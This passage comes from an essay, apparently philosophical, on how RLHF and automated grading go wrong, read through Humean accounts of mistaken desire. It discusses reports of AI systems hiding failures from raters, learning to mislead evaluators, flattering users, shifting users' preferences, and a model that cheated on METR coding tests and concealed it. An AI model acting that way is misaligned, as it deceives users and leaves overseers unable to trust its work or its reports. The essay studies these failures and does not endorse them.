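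It also wouldn't remove the problem of interpretation. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the same preferences can give an action different values, depending on how a model plans and what it expects its partner to do. If a system has desires, it can make mistakes by its own standard, but its desires would not determine what is good for a user, just as the developer's desires don't.

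### Goodhart's law

According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Edelman and colleagues give a chain of examples. A user wants meaningful connection, which a recommendation system records as engagement. The company counts daily active users, and investors look at quarterly revenue. Each quantity is a proxy, something people optimise in place of what they want, and each can rise while the user grows lonelier.

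The choice formula shows one way this can happen. Tom's score for the drink is 2 because he is only 90 per cent sure that it is gin, and it would be 5 if he were certain. A system trained to raise the score could give him real gin, or it could put a more convincing label on the petrol. Both raise the score to 5, but the second leaves him with a drink that is worth −25 to him. The more strongly the system is trained to raise the score, the more it matters that the score depends on Tom's beliefs as well as on what is in the glass.

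We can judge whether a proxy fails only if we say what it is a proxy for. A Humean can say it is a proxy for corrected desire, which is what a person would want if they made no factual or instrumental errors. By that standard, the label fails Tom because he wouldn't want the drink if he knew what it was. But a recommendation system doesn't fail a man who spends his evenings scrolling if he understands what it does to him and it frustrates none of his present or future desires. Other people may think he is wasting his life, but they would need a different standard to call the proxy a failure.

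Corrected desire may be unidentified, as Tom's is for anyone who has seen only his choices. There is then a fact about what he would want, and better evidence might reveal it. Corrected desire may also be indeterminate, because nothing about a person settles what she would want after correction or because she has no preference at all, and more data can't help with that. When Benavoli and colleagues model someone who must choose between options she can't compare, her answers vary from one occasion to the next, and a machine could easily misclassify this variation as carelessness. A reward model will still score each option. If the man with the two careers picks the army on the day someone asks him, the model will rank it above the church, but his desires don't rank either career above the other, so there is no correct ranking.

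## AI failures that rest on false beliefs or wrong means

Many AI failures begin with someone's mistake, often a rater's false belief about an answer or a developer's false belief about what the ratings measure. We can look for the rater's mistake by asking whether she would withdraw her preference if she learned the relevant fact. The man with the two careers, by contrast, has made no mistake that a reward model could copy.

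### The withdrawal test

Suppose a user asks whether it is safe to drink grapefruit juice with some new tablets. Answer A is yes, and answer B is a warning that the juice can raise the level of the drug in the blood. A rater chooses A because she thinks the warning is a myth, but she would switch to B if she learned that the warning was true. Her choice is a factual error with the same structure as the gin-and-petrol case, since she wanted to reward good advice and falsely believed that A was good advice.

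Another rater also thinks the warning is a myth, but she chose A only because her instructions told her to prefer the shorter answer. She would choose it again after learning the truth. Her belief is false, but her choice doesn't depend on it, so the choice is not a factual error. Answer A may still fail to satisfy the user's own desires.

A rater may change her preference when she learns something she had never considered, such as that the user is a pharmacist. She had been ignorant of that fact but had no false belief about it, like the man who had never thought about his cupboard.

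A reward model trained on these choices may correctly predict that most raters will choose A. But the developer is wrong if he takes the high score to mean that the juice is safe.

### Beliefs about what the system can do

A rater can also be wrong about the system she is helping to train. Sylee Dandekar and colleagues, in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, illustrate this with a self-driving car that can take a short road along the edge of a cliff or a long road well away from it. A rater watches a clip of each. The cliff road is better if the trained car can copy the clip exactly and keep driving that well. If the car is less capable, it may go over the edge, and the rater should have chosen the long road. A rater who chose the cliff road in that case saw both clips clearly but was mistaken about what the car would do after training.

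Common models of raters leave no room for this mistake. One assumes that a rater adds up the rewards she can see in each clip. Another assumes that she judges each action by how well things would go if the car drove perfectly from then on. Dandekar and colleagues replace perfect driving with whatever driving the rater expects:

P(clip 1 over clip 2) = exp(α ΣA₁) / (exp(α ΣA₁) + exp(α ΣA₂))

A is the advantage of an action, meaning how much better it is to take that action and then drive as the rater expects than to drive as she expects from the start. Σ sums the advantages in a clip, giving later ones less weight, and α has the same role as β in the earlier choice formula.

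Suppose that arriving by the cliff road is worth 10 to her, arriving by the long road 6, and going over the cliff −20. If she thinks the car has a 2 per cent chance of falling, the cliff road is worth 0.98 × 10 − 0.02 × 20 = 9.4. Both clips start at the same fork, so only the difference between 9.4 and 6 affects her choice. With α at 1, she chooses the cliff road about 97 per cent of the time. If she thinks the chance of falling is 20 per cent, the cliff road is worth 4, and she chooses it about 12 per cent of the time. She wants the same things in both cases. If she believes the chance is 2 per cent when it is really 20, she would usually withdraw her preference for the cliff road on learning the true figure.

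Dandekar and colleagues define an ideal belief as one that would lead a rater to compare a fixed set of clips in whatever way leads to the best system that training on those clips can produce. They use this belief as a reference point and don't propose that anyone calculate it.

They then bound how much reward the system can lose because of a mistaken belief. Let δ be the gap between the rater's estimate of one action's value in one situation and the estimate under the ideal belief. Let γ be the discount factor, a number below 1 by which rewards are multiplied for each step into the future. The system's expected total reward then falls short of the best achievable by at most δ/(1 − γ). If δ is 2 and γ is 0.9, the shortfall is at most 20.

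The bound holds because the mistake changes what the system does in only one situation, and the system loses at most δ each time. Even if it were in that situation at every step, the discounted loss would be at most δ(1 + γ + γ² + …), which equals δ/(1 − γ). With several mistakes, the bound uses the largest δ. A tighter version weights each mistake by how often the trained system encounters the situation, so a false belief about a road the car rarely takes causes little loss, and a gap too small to reverse the rater's choice causes none.

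The result assumes that the clips are one step long, that the rater always chooses what she thinks is better, and that training produces a system consistent with all her choices. It also assumes that the system stores a separate action for each situation. Dandekar and colleagues extend the result to raters who choose less reliably, but not to neural networks, in which a mistake about one situation can change behaviour in others. The proof treats the ideal belief as an accurate estimate of what the trained system will achieve, but the definition requires only that the belief lead to the best system.

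That difference matters in their simulation. An agent crosses a seven-by-seven grid towards a goal, avoiding two cliff squares. With some probability it makes a random move instead of the one it has learned. A simulated rater compares routes using her own estimate of that probability, which may be wrong. The table gives the average reward of the trained agents.

| Rater's estimate of random moves | True rate 0 | True rate 0.1 | True rate 0.3 | True rate 0.5 |
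|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.92 | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
| 0.1 | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
| 0.3 | 1.71 | −0.88 | −3.70 | −8.18 |
| 0.5 | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | −7.36 |

The correct estimate produced the best agent in three of the four columns. But when the true rate was 0.1, a rater who estimated it correctly produced an agent that earned 1.47, while one who thought the agent never moved at random produced an agent that earned 3.11. The margins of error are below 0.2, so chance is an unlikely explanation. When the true rate was 0.5, an estimate of 0.1 produced a worse agent than an estimate of 0, even though 0.1 was closer to the truth.

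The exception shows that the withdrawal test needs one more condition. A rater who wrongly thinks that the agent never moves at random would change some of her answers if we told her the true rate was 0.1, and the agent would then turn out worse. If she wants a good agent, her original answers served that desire better. As with Nate and his party, we should ask what an informed version of her would want the actual rater to answer. The informed rater would also know how training uses the answers and would want the original ones kept, so they are not mistakes, even though the actual rater is wrong about the agent.

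Dandekar and colleagues tested whether such beliefs affect real people's preferences by recruiting 259 people to compare clips of a simulated car. One group first watched a video in which the car obeyed the law and overtook safely. Another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third watched no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips, all of legal driving. In each pair, the car drove faster in one clip and more cautiously in the other. After dropping inattentive participants and evening out the groups, the researchers analysed 46 people in each, using only answers given with extreme confidence.

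People who had seen the crash had a stronger preference for cautious driving than people who had seen the safe video (p = 0.015). The effect was small, with a Cliff's delta of 0.31. If we picked one person at random from each of these two groups, the one who saw the crash would be 31 percentage points more likely to have the stronger preference than the weaker one. Neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video.

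The participants' written comments suggest that the videos changed what they thought of the car. But seeing a crash may also make people care more about safety, which would change their desires rather than their beliefs. The study also doesn't show that anyone was mistaken, because that depends on how the trained car would drive, and no such car existed. Dandekar and colleagues recommend showing raters a representative sample of the current system's behaviour. A developer could use the same method to create false beliefs by hiding the failures.

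### Faults the rater cannot see

Raters often judge a system's work without seeing all of it. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives a theoretical model of what training rewards in that case. In the model, the rater forms a belief about what she didn't see and prefers whichever result seems better on average given that belief. Ordinary RLHF treats her choices as if she had seen everything, so it rewards the system for how good its work looks to her.

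In one of their examples, an assistant that can hide error messages installs software, and the rater sees only a log. Suppose that a visible failure is worth −5 to her, a hidden failure −6, and no attempt 0. When the log is empty, she thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the assistant hid a failure and a 90 per cent chance that it didn't try. She therefore values an empty log at −0.6, which is better than the −5 for a visible failure, so an assistant trained on her choices learns to hide its failures.

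Her estimate of 10 per cent may have been accurate when she began. As training makes hiding more common, a silent log is much more often the result of a hidden failure, so her unchanged belief becomes false. Lang and colleagues show that the problem would disappear if she knew exactly how the system behaved and reasoned perfectly from that knowledge, though they consider this unrealistic.

An overly suspicious rater can also teach an assistant the wrong behavior. In another example, a successful installation produces no message unless the assistant prints a long report, which the rater would rather not read. If she suspects that silence means the assistant skipped the job, it learns to print the report every time. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification: the system makes the rater underestimate it less, but gives her less of what she really wants. They compare it to a doctoral student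 who spends a whole weekly meeting proving that he worked hard, leaving no time to discuss what to do next. They call the opposite failure deceptive inflation, in which the system scores better by making the rater overestimate it more.

Suppose one system is the best possible by the rater's choices but not by her desires, and another is the best by her desires but not by her choices. "When Your AIs Deceive You" proves that if what the rater sees is fully determined by what happened, the first system must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, compared with the second. The paper's definition of deception doesn't require the system to want anything, so the theorem leaves open whether the system is making a mistake of its own.

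A developer who knows what the rater believes can sometimes correct for it. In four small simulations, ordinary training never produced the best behaviour, while training that accounted for the rater's belief produced it in three, though Lang and colleagues attribute one of those successes to luck. It failed in the fourth because a successful installation looked the same to the rater whether or not the assistant had suppressed messages, so her choices could not show how much she minded the difference.

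A rater who rewards a log that omits a failure makes a factual error if she would withdraw her preference on learning of the failure. The developer misjudges his means if he believes that her approval reliably indicates success. If he knows that she can't see the failures but he has no better evidence, relying on her approval may be a reasonable risk.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small language models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs, then had people judge the results. The 35 people who judged the answers had three minutes for each and could consult the story. The ten students who judged the programs had ten minutes for each and could run them. Everyone earned more for correct judgments.

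Training raised the evaluators' approval rate for the models' work by 6.0 or 9.4 percentage points on the questions, depending on the reward model, and by 14.3 points on the programs, but the share of correct work hardly changed. Evaluators also accepted wrong work more often. Their error rate on it rose from 41.0 to 65.1 per cent on the questions with a reward model built for that task, from 46.7 to 70.2 per cent with a general one, and from 29.6 to 47.9 per cent on the programs. Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness, and these did better at the tasks and misled people far less often.

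The evaluators' mistakes clearly pass the withdrawal test, since they were trying to find the right answer and would lose money by approving a wrong one. Whether ordinary RLHF produces such mistakes is less clear. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the reward models for the question task never saw the stories. The model in training saw versions so short that 86 to 88 per cent of the questions couldn't be answered from them. Since it had little chance to learn to answer correctly, it isn't surprising that it learned to be persuasive.

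When they corrected these faults and used a newer model, accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent during training, and the score no longer rose at the expense of accuracy. However, they reran only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the study with people. In another run, they kept the newer model but made the missing text unavailable again. The model learned little but again showed no sign of exploiting the score, so the choice of model or one of their smaller changes may explain part of the difference. Wen and colleagues told them that the limited information was deliberate, because real evaluators don't have all the information either.

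Chandna and colleagues don't dispute that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead people. Their criticism doesn't excuse the original evaluators, who did approve wrong answers, but it also bears on the developer. A developer who wants correct answers but trains a model on a score that can't measure correctness has misjudged the means to that end, and the evaluators' errors follow from that mistake. The experiment is therefore good evidence about set-ups with this flaw, but weak evidence of how often well-built ones mislead people.

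### Sycophancy

Sycophancy is the tendency of AI systems to agree with users, flatter them or endorse their actions when the facts don't warrant it. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) notes that researchers have used the word for agreeing with false claims, taking the user's side in personal conflicts, supporting the user's political views, and accepting the user's framing of a question. Only the first always involves a false statement, so we can't assume that everyone who likes a sycophantic answer is mistaken about something.

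In the best-known case, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model not only flattered users but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it thinks this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

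Before OpenAI released the update, a few expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. But the standard evaluations, none of which measured sycophancy, looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI released it because of these results and later called this "the wrong call". According to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone*, OpenAI said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback and underestimated users' long-term preferences.

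By that account, OpenAI misjudged its means. It wanted a model that would serve its users well, believed that their immediate reactions showed whether the model did so, and reversed its decision within days of learning otherwise. The testers' doubts make the mistake less excusable, but it still isn't a means-end failure, because the company hadn't concluded that the update would frustrate its aim. If OpenAI had wanted only thumbs-up ratings, it would not have had this reason to call the release a mistake.

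The users who pressed thumbs-up are harder to judge. Suppose a woman shows an assistant her bakery plan to find out whether a bank will lend her money. The assistant calls the plan superb, and she gives the response a thumbs-up. If she would take back the rating on learning that the assistant praises every plan, she has made a factual error. Now suppose another woman shows it the same plan the night before her meeting with the bank. She already knows that it praises every plan, and she wants some encouragement. She has no reason to take back her rating, so it is not a mistake by Humean standards.

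The two ratings are identical in OpenAI's data. OpenAI said in its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that a single default personality can't suit everyone when 500 million people use ChatGPT each week. This is true, but it applies only to differences in what women like these want. A default that praises every plan would fail the woman who wants to know about the loan, even if most users enjoyed the praise.

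Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested 11 AI models in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* and found that the models endorsed users' actions 50 per cent more often than people did. They also gave the models posts from an internet forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong. The models sided with the writer in an average of 51 per cent of these cases.

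They then ran two experiments. In one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI model for eight rounds. On a seven-point scale, those who talked to a sycophantic version ended up about one point more convinced that they were in the right and about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated its answers about 9 per cent higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. In the other experiment, 804 people read about an imaginary conflict, and the effects on their judgment were larger.

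These results don't by themselves show that the participants made factual errors. In the live experiment, nobody checked who had been in the wrong. In the experiment with imaginary conflicts, the non-sycophantic answers told people that they were at fault, so part of the difference in results may come from the criticism and not from the flattery. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* addresses this problem by adding a neutral assistant that presents several perspectives.

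Cheng and colleagues also found that the sycophantic model mentioned the other person in the conflict, and that person's point of view, less often. A Humean can use this finding to explain what a user might get wrong. Suppose a man wants to keep a friend but decides not to apologise because he thinks she has forgotten the quarrel. If she is still hurt, and the assistant's praise kept him from considering that, he has misjudged the means to something he wants. If he doesn't care about the friendship and understands how she feels, the assistant's support may be bad for her, but it hasn't led him into error.

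People often say that they want the truth from AI. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, cite an international survey in which people mentioned truthfulness more than any other value. They tested four versions of one language model, one instructed to put accuracy first, one to be mildly sycophantic, one to be strongly sycophantic, and one given no special instructions. They measured how often each version answered factual questions correctly after a simulated user repeatedly pressed a wrong answer. The version instructed to put accuracy first was right 81.9 per cent of the time, the version without special instructions 59.6 per cent and the strongly sycophantic version 8.7 per cent.

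Naveed and Fain then had 200 people discuss political questions with one of the four versions, while another 198 used one for feedback on their emails. People found the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, and trusted it less than the version without instructions. The personalities did not significantly affect how often people changed their opinions or the quality of their finished emails.

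These people may want both the truth and good manners, so their low marks for respect don't show that they were wrong about what they wanted. The study also doesn't show anyone accepting a falsehood, since the accuracy figures come from a separate test and the political questions had no agreed answers. The trust ratings are better evidence of error. If someone trusts an assistant because she thinks it will stand by a correct answer, and she trusts the accurate version less than one that gives way much more often, she is mistaken about the assistants. She would presumably change her rating if she saw the test results. But if trusting an assistant means feeling comfortable with it, those results need not change her mind.

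### High scores without the task

Developers increasingly use programs or other models instead of people to grade a system's work during training. An automatic grader has no desires to be wrong about, but it can give a high grade to work that fails. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) calls this a silent false positive and warns that training can then reward a system for work that doesn't accomplish the task.

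*Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews research on such graders and finds that language models tend to accept too many wrong answers. On one set of mathematics problems, a model accepted 33.6 per cent of wrong answers and rejected 16.2 per cent of right ones. If half of a system's answers were right, about 29 per cent of the answers this grader rewarded would be wrong. Some graders instead reject too many right answers. In another test, one accepted only 2.0 per cent of wrong answers but rejected 39.2 per cent of right ones.

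The pattern of a grader's mistakes can matter more than their number. In an experiment in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), a grader accepted any number close enough to the right answer. The researchers then halved the range of wrong answers it accepted and put the whole range on one side of the right answer, so that it accepted, say, small overestimates but no underestimates. The new grader accepted fewer wrong answers at the start, but training went worse, apparently because its errors pushed the system steadily in one direction. A developer who chose this grader for its lower error rate would have misjudged the means to his end.

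A developer can use a grader he knows is imperfect without making a mistake, because a cheap grader that is usually right may serve him better than an expensive one that is always right. But suppose he learns that his system's scores are rising because it exploits the grader's weaknesses. If he still wants working programs and believes he can get them only by changing the grader, leaving it alone is a means-end failure.

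The problem also affects attempts to measure what AI systems can do. In June 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR 2026). METR tries to estimate a model's 50 per cent time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time (Transformer, *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*). It bases the estimate on more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day.

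METR says a model cheats when it improves its result by exploiting faults in the test or breaking a task's rules. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had tested in the same way. When METR counted the cheating attempts as failures, as it normally does, it estimated a time horizon of 11.3 hours (95 per cent confidence interval 5 to 40 hours). When it counted them as successes, the estimate was over 270 hours. When it left them out, the estimate was 71 hours, but the interval ran from 13 to 11,400 hours because no data remained for several of the long tasks. METR doesn't regard any of these figures as a robust measure of what the model can do.

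METR therefore made no factual error, since it didn't treat a passed test as proof of a completed task. A reader who takes the highest figure to mean that GPT-5.6 Sol can do seven weeks of honest programming would make one. (OpenAI had the right to review and approve the report before publication, but METR says that it changed none of its conclusions as a result.)

It is harder to say whether OpenAI made a mistake in training the model. If it rewarded the model for passing tests because it wanted programs that do what users ask, and the rewards taught the model to cheat, then it chose a poor means. METR's report doesn't establish this. It describes how the model behaved during an evaluation, and METR thinks the wording of the instructions can also affect how often a model cheats.

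The model may have made no mistake. If it wants a high score, cheating that METR fails to detect is an effective means to one. If it wants nothing, it has no desire by which its behaviour could count as a mistake. It can make a factual error only if it wants something, for instance to do the task as the user intended, and wrongly believes that its solution does so. METR observed that the model sometimes concealed its misbehaviour, which is hard to explain as an innocent misunderstanding of the task. If the model wanted to do the task properly, knew that this required following the rules, and broke them anyway, it would resemble the woman at the bus stop. But we would need evidence other than a high score that it wanted to do the task properly.

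## AI failures that involve inconsistent, absent, altered or informed preferences

The withdrawal test gives no clear answer if a rater expressed conflicting preferences, if she never had a preference, or if the system itself gave her the preference. It gives a clear answer about a prejudiced rater who has her facts right, but many people will find that answer hard to accept.

### Raters who contradict themselves

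Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, searched two public datasets for people who had scored similar material differently. Raters scored language models' answers in PRISM and the harmfulness of requests to a model in *PluriHarms* (2026), both on scales that run to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues counted two scores by the same person as inconsistent if the prompts were similar and the scores differed by at least 15 points. In PRISM, 136 of 683 similar pairs were inconsistent (20 per cent), and in PluriHarms 240 of 673 were (36 per cent).

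They also report medians for individual raters. In PluriHarms, the median rater was inconsistent on 36.7 per cent of her pairs, close to the overall rate. In PRISM, the median is 56.4 per cent, nearly three times the overall rate. This gap could arise because a median counts every rater equally, however many pairs she contributed, but the PRISM median more probably comes from a larger set of pairs than the overall rate does. An appendix reports that 54.9 per cent of 43,933 PRISM pairs were inconsistent, but doesn't explicitly identify this set as the source of the median.

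Neither PRISM figure is a good estimate of how often people contradict themselves. Ghafouri and colleagues matched pairs by their prompts, but a model can answer the same prompt well on one occasion and badly on another. A rater who gives the good answer 80 and the bad one 40 is not being inconsistent. Only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs contain identical answers, and in 44 of those the same model produced both. These 44 pairs are the strongest evidence of inconsistency, and their scores differ by 35 points on average. One rater scored the same friendly reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

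Even this doesn't prove that her preferences were inconsistent in the sense that matters to a Humean, because she gave the three scores at different times. She may have changed her mind, or compared the greeting with different answers each time, as Maurice compared staying at home with different trips. Neither explanation is very plausible for a greeting. Ghafouri and colleagues think she had no preference about it.

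They put 25 of the 44 cases in this category. They call another 14 constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever they notice. In four cases the rater seems to have misread the answer or the task, and in the remaining case the rater seems to have had a real but unsettled view.

A Humean would judge these two cases differently. One rater gave an answer that merely repeated the user's question a score of 47 on one occasion and 1 on another. She presumably hadn't noticed the repetition when she gave it 47, and would take that score back, so the 47 was a factual error. Another rater gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether the rapper Kanye West is a good role model. She may like balance and dislike evasion, and may have noticed the balance on one day and the evasion on the other. Neither score has to rest on a false belief, and a desire formed a minute ago is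 still a desire. If she would settle on, say, 60 after considering both aspects, both of her scores were hasty, but there may be no score she would settle on.

The classification depends heavily on the researchers' judgment. They labelled all 18 inconsistencies about greetings, thanks and similar exchanges as cases without a preference, and they present the link between type of content and label as evidence for their categories. But one of their grounds for applying the label was that they couldn't think of any preference a person might have about the content, so the link partly results from how they applied it. They acknowledge that they can't observe what raters were thinking. They also studied only inconsistent scores, so their figures don't show how many consistent scores were given without a preference.

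The PluriHarms figures need a different correction because the 673 pairs of scores come from 100 raters but only seven pairs of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues judge that the prompts in four of those pairs differ in ways that should affect the score. In one pair, the first prompt is about how a school records grades and the second is about what personal details it keeps about its pupils. A careful rater would therefore produce many of the 240 differences. For the three pairs they consider equivalent, the scores differed by more than 30 points in 16.7 per cent of the comparisons.

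In the most extreme case, a rater gave a harm score of 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version. Ghafouri and colleagues call this a constructed preference. But a harm score is a judgment about the world, and if the two requests are equally dangerous, at least one of her scores is wrong whatever she wants. She may not have understood the jargon in the second version, in which case she would withdraw the 0 once someone explained it. The prompts also may not be equivalent. Raters scored the first version about 15 points higher on average, so many of them saw a difference that the researchers had dismissed.

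### Removing inconsistent raters

Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing inconsistent raters changes the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6 per cent of prompts. They measured a rater's inconsistency on a theme, such as self-harm, by dividing the variance of her scores on that theme by the variance expected from the same number of her scores picked at random. A ratio near 1 means that her scores on the theme are as scattered as her scores in general. The researchers then split the raters at the median ratio, repeatedly drew five at a time, and counted a prompt as harmful if most of the five scored it above 50.

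Drawing only from the more consistent half, rather than from everyone, changed the verdict on 17 prompts, while drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11. Ghafouri and colleagues don't show how 18.6 per cent follows from these numbers. The 11 changes also suggest that some verdicts are close enough to depend on who happens to be in the group, regardless of their consistency.

The more consistent half of the raters scored requests as 13.2 points more harmful on average, and Ghafouri and colleagues take this to show that inconsistency makes verdicts more permissive. Part of the difference may come from their measure. A rater who gives every request about self-harm a high score will have a low ratio and count as more consistent. A rater who distinguishes a worried parent's question from a request for methods will have a higher ratio, though she hasn't contradicted herself.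 A developer who removes her to clean up his data has misjudged his means. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is unknown whether removing raters in this way improves a reward model, because they didn't train one.

### Answers with no preference behind them

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that many people who were asked the same political question months apart gave almost random answers. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes, because the people who give them have no opinion or preference on the question. Ghafouri and colleagues cite later research suggesting that people give these answers to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Adding a "don't know" option to a survey can change the results dramatically.

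Suppose a rater has to choose between two greetings and doesn't care which is better. She makes no mistake whichever she clicks, because she has no desire about greetings that her choice could fail to serve, and either click serves her desire to finish the task and get paid. But a developer who takes her click as evidence that she prefers that greeting is wrong. His error is the first kind Hume described, because he supposes that a preference exists when it does not.

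Non-attitudes can distort a reward model even if only some raters have them. Suppose that 100 raters compare answers A and B. Thirty prefer A, ten prefer B, and sixty have no preference. If the sixty choose at random, A will get about 60 votes, and the reward model will score A about 0.4 higher than B. It would have scored A about 1.1 higher if only the forty raters with a preference had voted. If the sixty always choose whichever answer comes first, A will get 90 votes when it comes first and 30 when it comes second. The model may then learn that people prefer B if A usually comes second.

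Developers can look for non-attitudes by repeating questions. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5 to 8 per cent of a rater's items, with at least 20 others in between so that she doesn't remember her first answer. A rater who chooses at random between two answers will repeat her choice about half the time, but one who always clicks on the first answer will look perfectly consistent unless the developer also reverses the order of the answers. A "no preference" button would help with both problems if raters are willing to use it.

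Asking raters the same question again can't reveal that they understand it differently. One may take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean comforting. Both can have stable preferences and report them accurately. A developer who concludes that they disagree about which answer is more informative is mistaken about what the second rater meant.

A model trained on non-attitudes does not necessarily fail anyone. If neither raters nor users care which greeting it uses, no greeting it learns will frustrate a desire. But raters are sometimes indifferent to things that matter to users, such as the tone of a reply to someone whose father has just died. The model may then fail users even though it did not copy a mistaken preference from any rater.

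### A majority that goes round in circles

Combining several people's preferences can produce a cycle even if each person's preferences are consistent. For example, three raters might rank a short, a full and a cautious answer to a medical question.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Short | Full | Cautious |
| Ben | Full | Cautious | Short |
| Carla | Cautious | Short | Full |

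Ana and Carla prefer the short answer to the full one. Ana and Ben prefer the full answer to the cautious one, and Ben and Carla prefer the cautious answer to the short one. Each answer therefore loses to another by two votes to one. The French mathematician Condorcet described this pattern in the eighteenth century.

The diner's own preferences formed a cycle, so she had an inconsistency to resolve, and the waiter could use a money pump on her. Here no rater needs correcting, because each has a clear ranking and, we can suppose, no false beliefs about the answers. It would be a mistake to treat the three raters as one person with confused desires, because the group has no desires apart from theirs.

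A reward model treats them this way, since it gives each answer a single score. If the developer collects all nine comparisons, every answer wins half of those it appears in, so the best-fitting scores are equal. The model then predicts an even split on every pair, although two of the three raters agree on each one. A developer who concludes that the raters are indifferent is wrong about all three.

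The result can be worse if no rater compares the cautious answer with the short one. The model scores the short answer 0.69 above the full one and the full answer 0.69 above the cautious one, so it predicts that 80 per cent of raters would choose the short answer over the cautious one. In fact, only one in three would. Leaving out a different pair would have put a different answer first.

Developers rarely ask every rater about every pair, so they often can't tell whether a cycle in pooled data comes from disagreement between raters or from one rater's inconsistency. If they discard answers that conflict with the rest, they could be discarding those of consistent people. One alternative is to predict each rater's judgments separately, which *PluriHarms* reports was significantly more accurate than predicting a consensus. Its raters all lived in the United States and judged requests in English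 rather than a model's answers, so the advantage may be larger or smaller elsewhere.

The cycle no longer matters if Ana, Ben and Carla can each have their own version of the assistant. If they must share one, each answer is one person's favourite and another's last choice, so their rankings give the developer no reason to pick one over the others. He can draw lots or alternate between the answers, but a Humean can't tell him which one the group really wants.

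### Systems that change what people want

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) considers systems that change the preferences they are supposed to satisfy, whereas in the cases so far the raters' preferences, where they had any, didn't depend on the system. In one example, a user asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for fast food. If the assistant's developer has trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, it may learn that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging good habits, which leaves her eating badly but truly satisfied.

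In their other main example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, but seeing them would make him want to. Showing him one is worth −100 to him as he is now and 100 once he has changed. Suppose leaving him alone is worth 0. A system that adds up Bob's satisfaction at each step will get −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 over three steps if it shows him conspiracy theories, and 0 if it doesn't. Every further step adds another 100, so the longer the system expects to deal with Bob, the more it gains by changing him.

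Carroll and colleagues think recommendation systems trained to maximise clicks over time have roughly this objective. A developer could instead judge every step by what Bob wanted at the start. The system would then leave him alone. But if he had started out as a conspiracy theorist, it would show him conspiracy theories for ever, even if he might otherwise have grown out of them. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. They compare eight objectives and find that each either encourages undesirable influence or makes the system too cautious to be useful. One of the most cautious permits an action only if it is at least as good as doing nothing by the standards of every person the user might become. *Constructive Alignment* points out that doing nothing always passes this test and that often little else will.

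Carroll and colleagues also observe that the influence can seem welcome if the same numbers are given a different story. For instance, Bob might dislike opera but become an enthusiast after a few evenings of it. A Humean can explain part of the difference between the stories by whether Bob's new desire depends on a false belief. The model leaves this out because it uses a single variable for his beliefs, preferences and emotions.

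Suppose that Bob comes to want conspiracy theories because he believes they tell him the truth about the government. He still wants the truth, and would lose interest if he learned that the theories were false. His new desire rests on a factual error, and we can say so without preferring his old tastes to his new ones. Now suppose that he knows the theories are nonsense but has come to find them entertaining. By his present desires, he makes no mistake in asking for more. The same distinction applies to the woman who wanted to eat healthily. The assistant has led her into error if it soothed her by telling her that fast food was harmless and she still wants a long life, but not if she knows the risks and has stopped caring about them.

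Bob's earlier self may still have made a mistake. If he signed up because he thought the system would leave his tastes alone, he would have refused had he known it would change them, so signing up was a factual error relative to the desires he had then. His being glad about it now doesn't change that. But the error was in his decision to sign up, and it gives him no reason to change back now.

The case is awkward for subjectivists who, like Sobel, give weight to a person's later desires. Sobel's principle implies that the desires the system will create in Bob already give him some reason to let it create them. If those desires were strong enough, they could justify almost anything the system did to him. Sobel could exclude desires that come from outside influence, but that would also exclude much of what people learn to want from parents, teachers and friends. It seems better to say that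 Bob's present objection gives him a strong reason to refuse, as the young Russian's ideals gave him a reason to sign away his land, though Bob's later desires may sometimes outweigh that reason.

### Evidence of changed preferences

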